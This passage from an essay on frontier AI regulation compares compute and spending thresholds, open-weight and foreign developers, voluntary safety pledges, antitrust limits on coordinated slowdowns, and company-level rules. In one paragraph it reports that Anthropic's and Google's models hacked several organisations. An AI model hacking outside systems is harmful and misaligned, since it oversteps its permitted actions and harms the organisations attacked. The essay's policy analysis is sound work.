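American companies could end up following a reporting rule that foreign competitors ignore. California's definition doesn't depend on where a developer is based, but the state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets. Under the conditions in Anthropic's framework, many foreign developers might not have to report. Its compute threshold of 10^25 would cover some models that California's definition misses, but its dollar conditions could exempt their developers. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which suggests that some Chinese developers' budgets are far below the frontier.

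The disadvantage to American companies depends on what the rule requires. A report that costs a few million dollars hardly affects a race between companies spending billions, but a requirement to wait for approval could affect it a lot. Governments also have some influence over foreign companies, which usually want customers abroad. The EU's duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, and an American law could bar cloud companies from selling access to a foreign model whose developer hadn't filed a report.

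That would not stop people from downloading an open-weight model, but anyone can test such a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to run its tests. A government institute could therefore fill in most of the evaluation section of a missing report, using the same tests and conditions as other companies. It would have to estimate the training compute from the model's size and whatever the developer has published about its data.

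Revenue thresholds work badly for open-weight developers. A developer that gives away a powerful model may sell very little, so it stays in the lower tier however many people use the model. It also can't withdraw the weights if someone discovers a dangerous capability after release, so testing before release matters more for it than for a company that can switch its model off. A spending threshold would cover the richest of these developers. For the others, the regulator could pay for a few common tests, since society has more to gain from the results than the developer does.

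### Voluntary promises and antitrust law

Voluntary commitments avoid the need to decide which developers a rule should cover, but they apply only to the companies that make them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. That month, Anthropic also promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its systems, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace* (2026).

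Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it had delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models, which Mathur's account doesn't mention. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays".

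Amodei said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months and only Anthropic had to wait six weeks, it would lose almost half its lead. If every American company waited six weeks, their order wouldn't change, but they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China.

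So far there is little sign that investors have punished Anthropic. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the company's shares were up 8% after the news, and EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush expected little near-term effect on revenue or computing costs. The rise is weak evidence that delay does little financial harm. At a market value of about $1.3 trillion, 8% is roughly $100 billion, so other news or expectations probably contributed. If customers leave because a model arrives late, the lost revenue would not appear in the accounts until 2027.

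A company that voluntarily looks for problems and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before it announced in July that its models had hacked three organisations. Google revealed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If both companies had to search for such incidents and report them by the same deadline, their totals would be easier to compare.

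Rivals could try to share these costs by agreeing to slow down together, but doing so could violate American antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output, like a deal between manufacturers to make fewer goods. If the court saw it as a naked restriction, with no purpose except to limit production, it would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Otherwise the court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

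Even under the rule of reason, a court might not consider public safety a benefit. An engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, saying that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

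Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Holland & Knight advises that companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Embedded evaluators carry even less risk, because a company can admit them without an agreement with its rivals.

These problems largely disappear if the government makes the rule. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, even if it requires all of them to report the same facts or wait the same number of days. Antitrust law also generally lets rivals lobby together for a statute, so it does little to stop companies from writing one that suits them. Sacks called the waiver companies were seeking permission to "form a cartel". That fear is reasonable for a private agreement, where the companies would choose the terms and police each other, but it applies much less to a public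 rule that a legislature debates and a regulator enforces.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company to avoid many disputes about models. They think AI is more like banking than medicine, because developers keep changing their systems and new attacks keep appearing. Regulators approve drugs one by one because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal procedures fail, so many financial rules apply to the institution.

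They also argue that models can be more dangerous when used together. A company could run hundreds of small models on a difficult task without any of them exceeding a compute threshold. It could also combine a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. A rule that covers the company would require it to report on such combinations.

A company test would also resolve some of the harder questions about counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model keeps learning after release, or if a covered model discovers a more efficient design that the company uses to train a new model below the threshold. Under a spending test, the company remains covered in both cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that legislators would need to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

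Writers who favour compute thresholds make most of the counterarguments. In its comments, LawAI recommends judging a definition partly by how well it tracks risk and how hard it is to evade. Research spending is only loosely related to risk, since an efficient laboratory can build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Bommasani and colleagues raised a similar objection about DeepSeek.

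Accounting choices also affect reported spending. Suppose two laboratories each use 450 million chip-hours a year for research. One rents its chips at $2.50 an hour and spends $1.125 billion, above Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion. The other belongs to a cloud company that charges it $1 an hour, so it records only $450 million and avoids the rule. The law could value everyone's chip-hours at the same market price, but the regulator would have to audit compute after all.

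Four invented developers show what each test would miss:

| Developer | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion of research spending | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and $60 million of spending | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Low-cost foreign laboratory with a model of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and $300 million of spending | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Company running hundreds of models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP together, with $3 billion of spending | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
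| Frontier laboratory with a model of 10^27 FLOP and $8 billion of spending | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Requiring a developer to meet both tests protects the start-up, as Sacks wants, but it also exempts the foreign laboratory and the company with many small models. A rule that applied to any developer meeting either test would cover all four and burden the start-up.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which a model brings its developer under the law, but the duties apply to the company as a whole. California already does something like this when it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers. A legislature could go further and ask for a short report from any developer that meets either test, but require audits and safety frameworks only from those that meet both. The start-up would report its compute and the evaluations it had run, and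 the company with many small models would describe how it uses them together. If either report revealed a serious danger, the regulator could extend the heavier duties to that developer, giving its reasons and enough time to comply.
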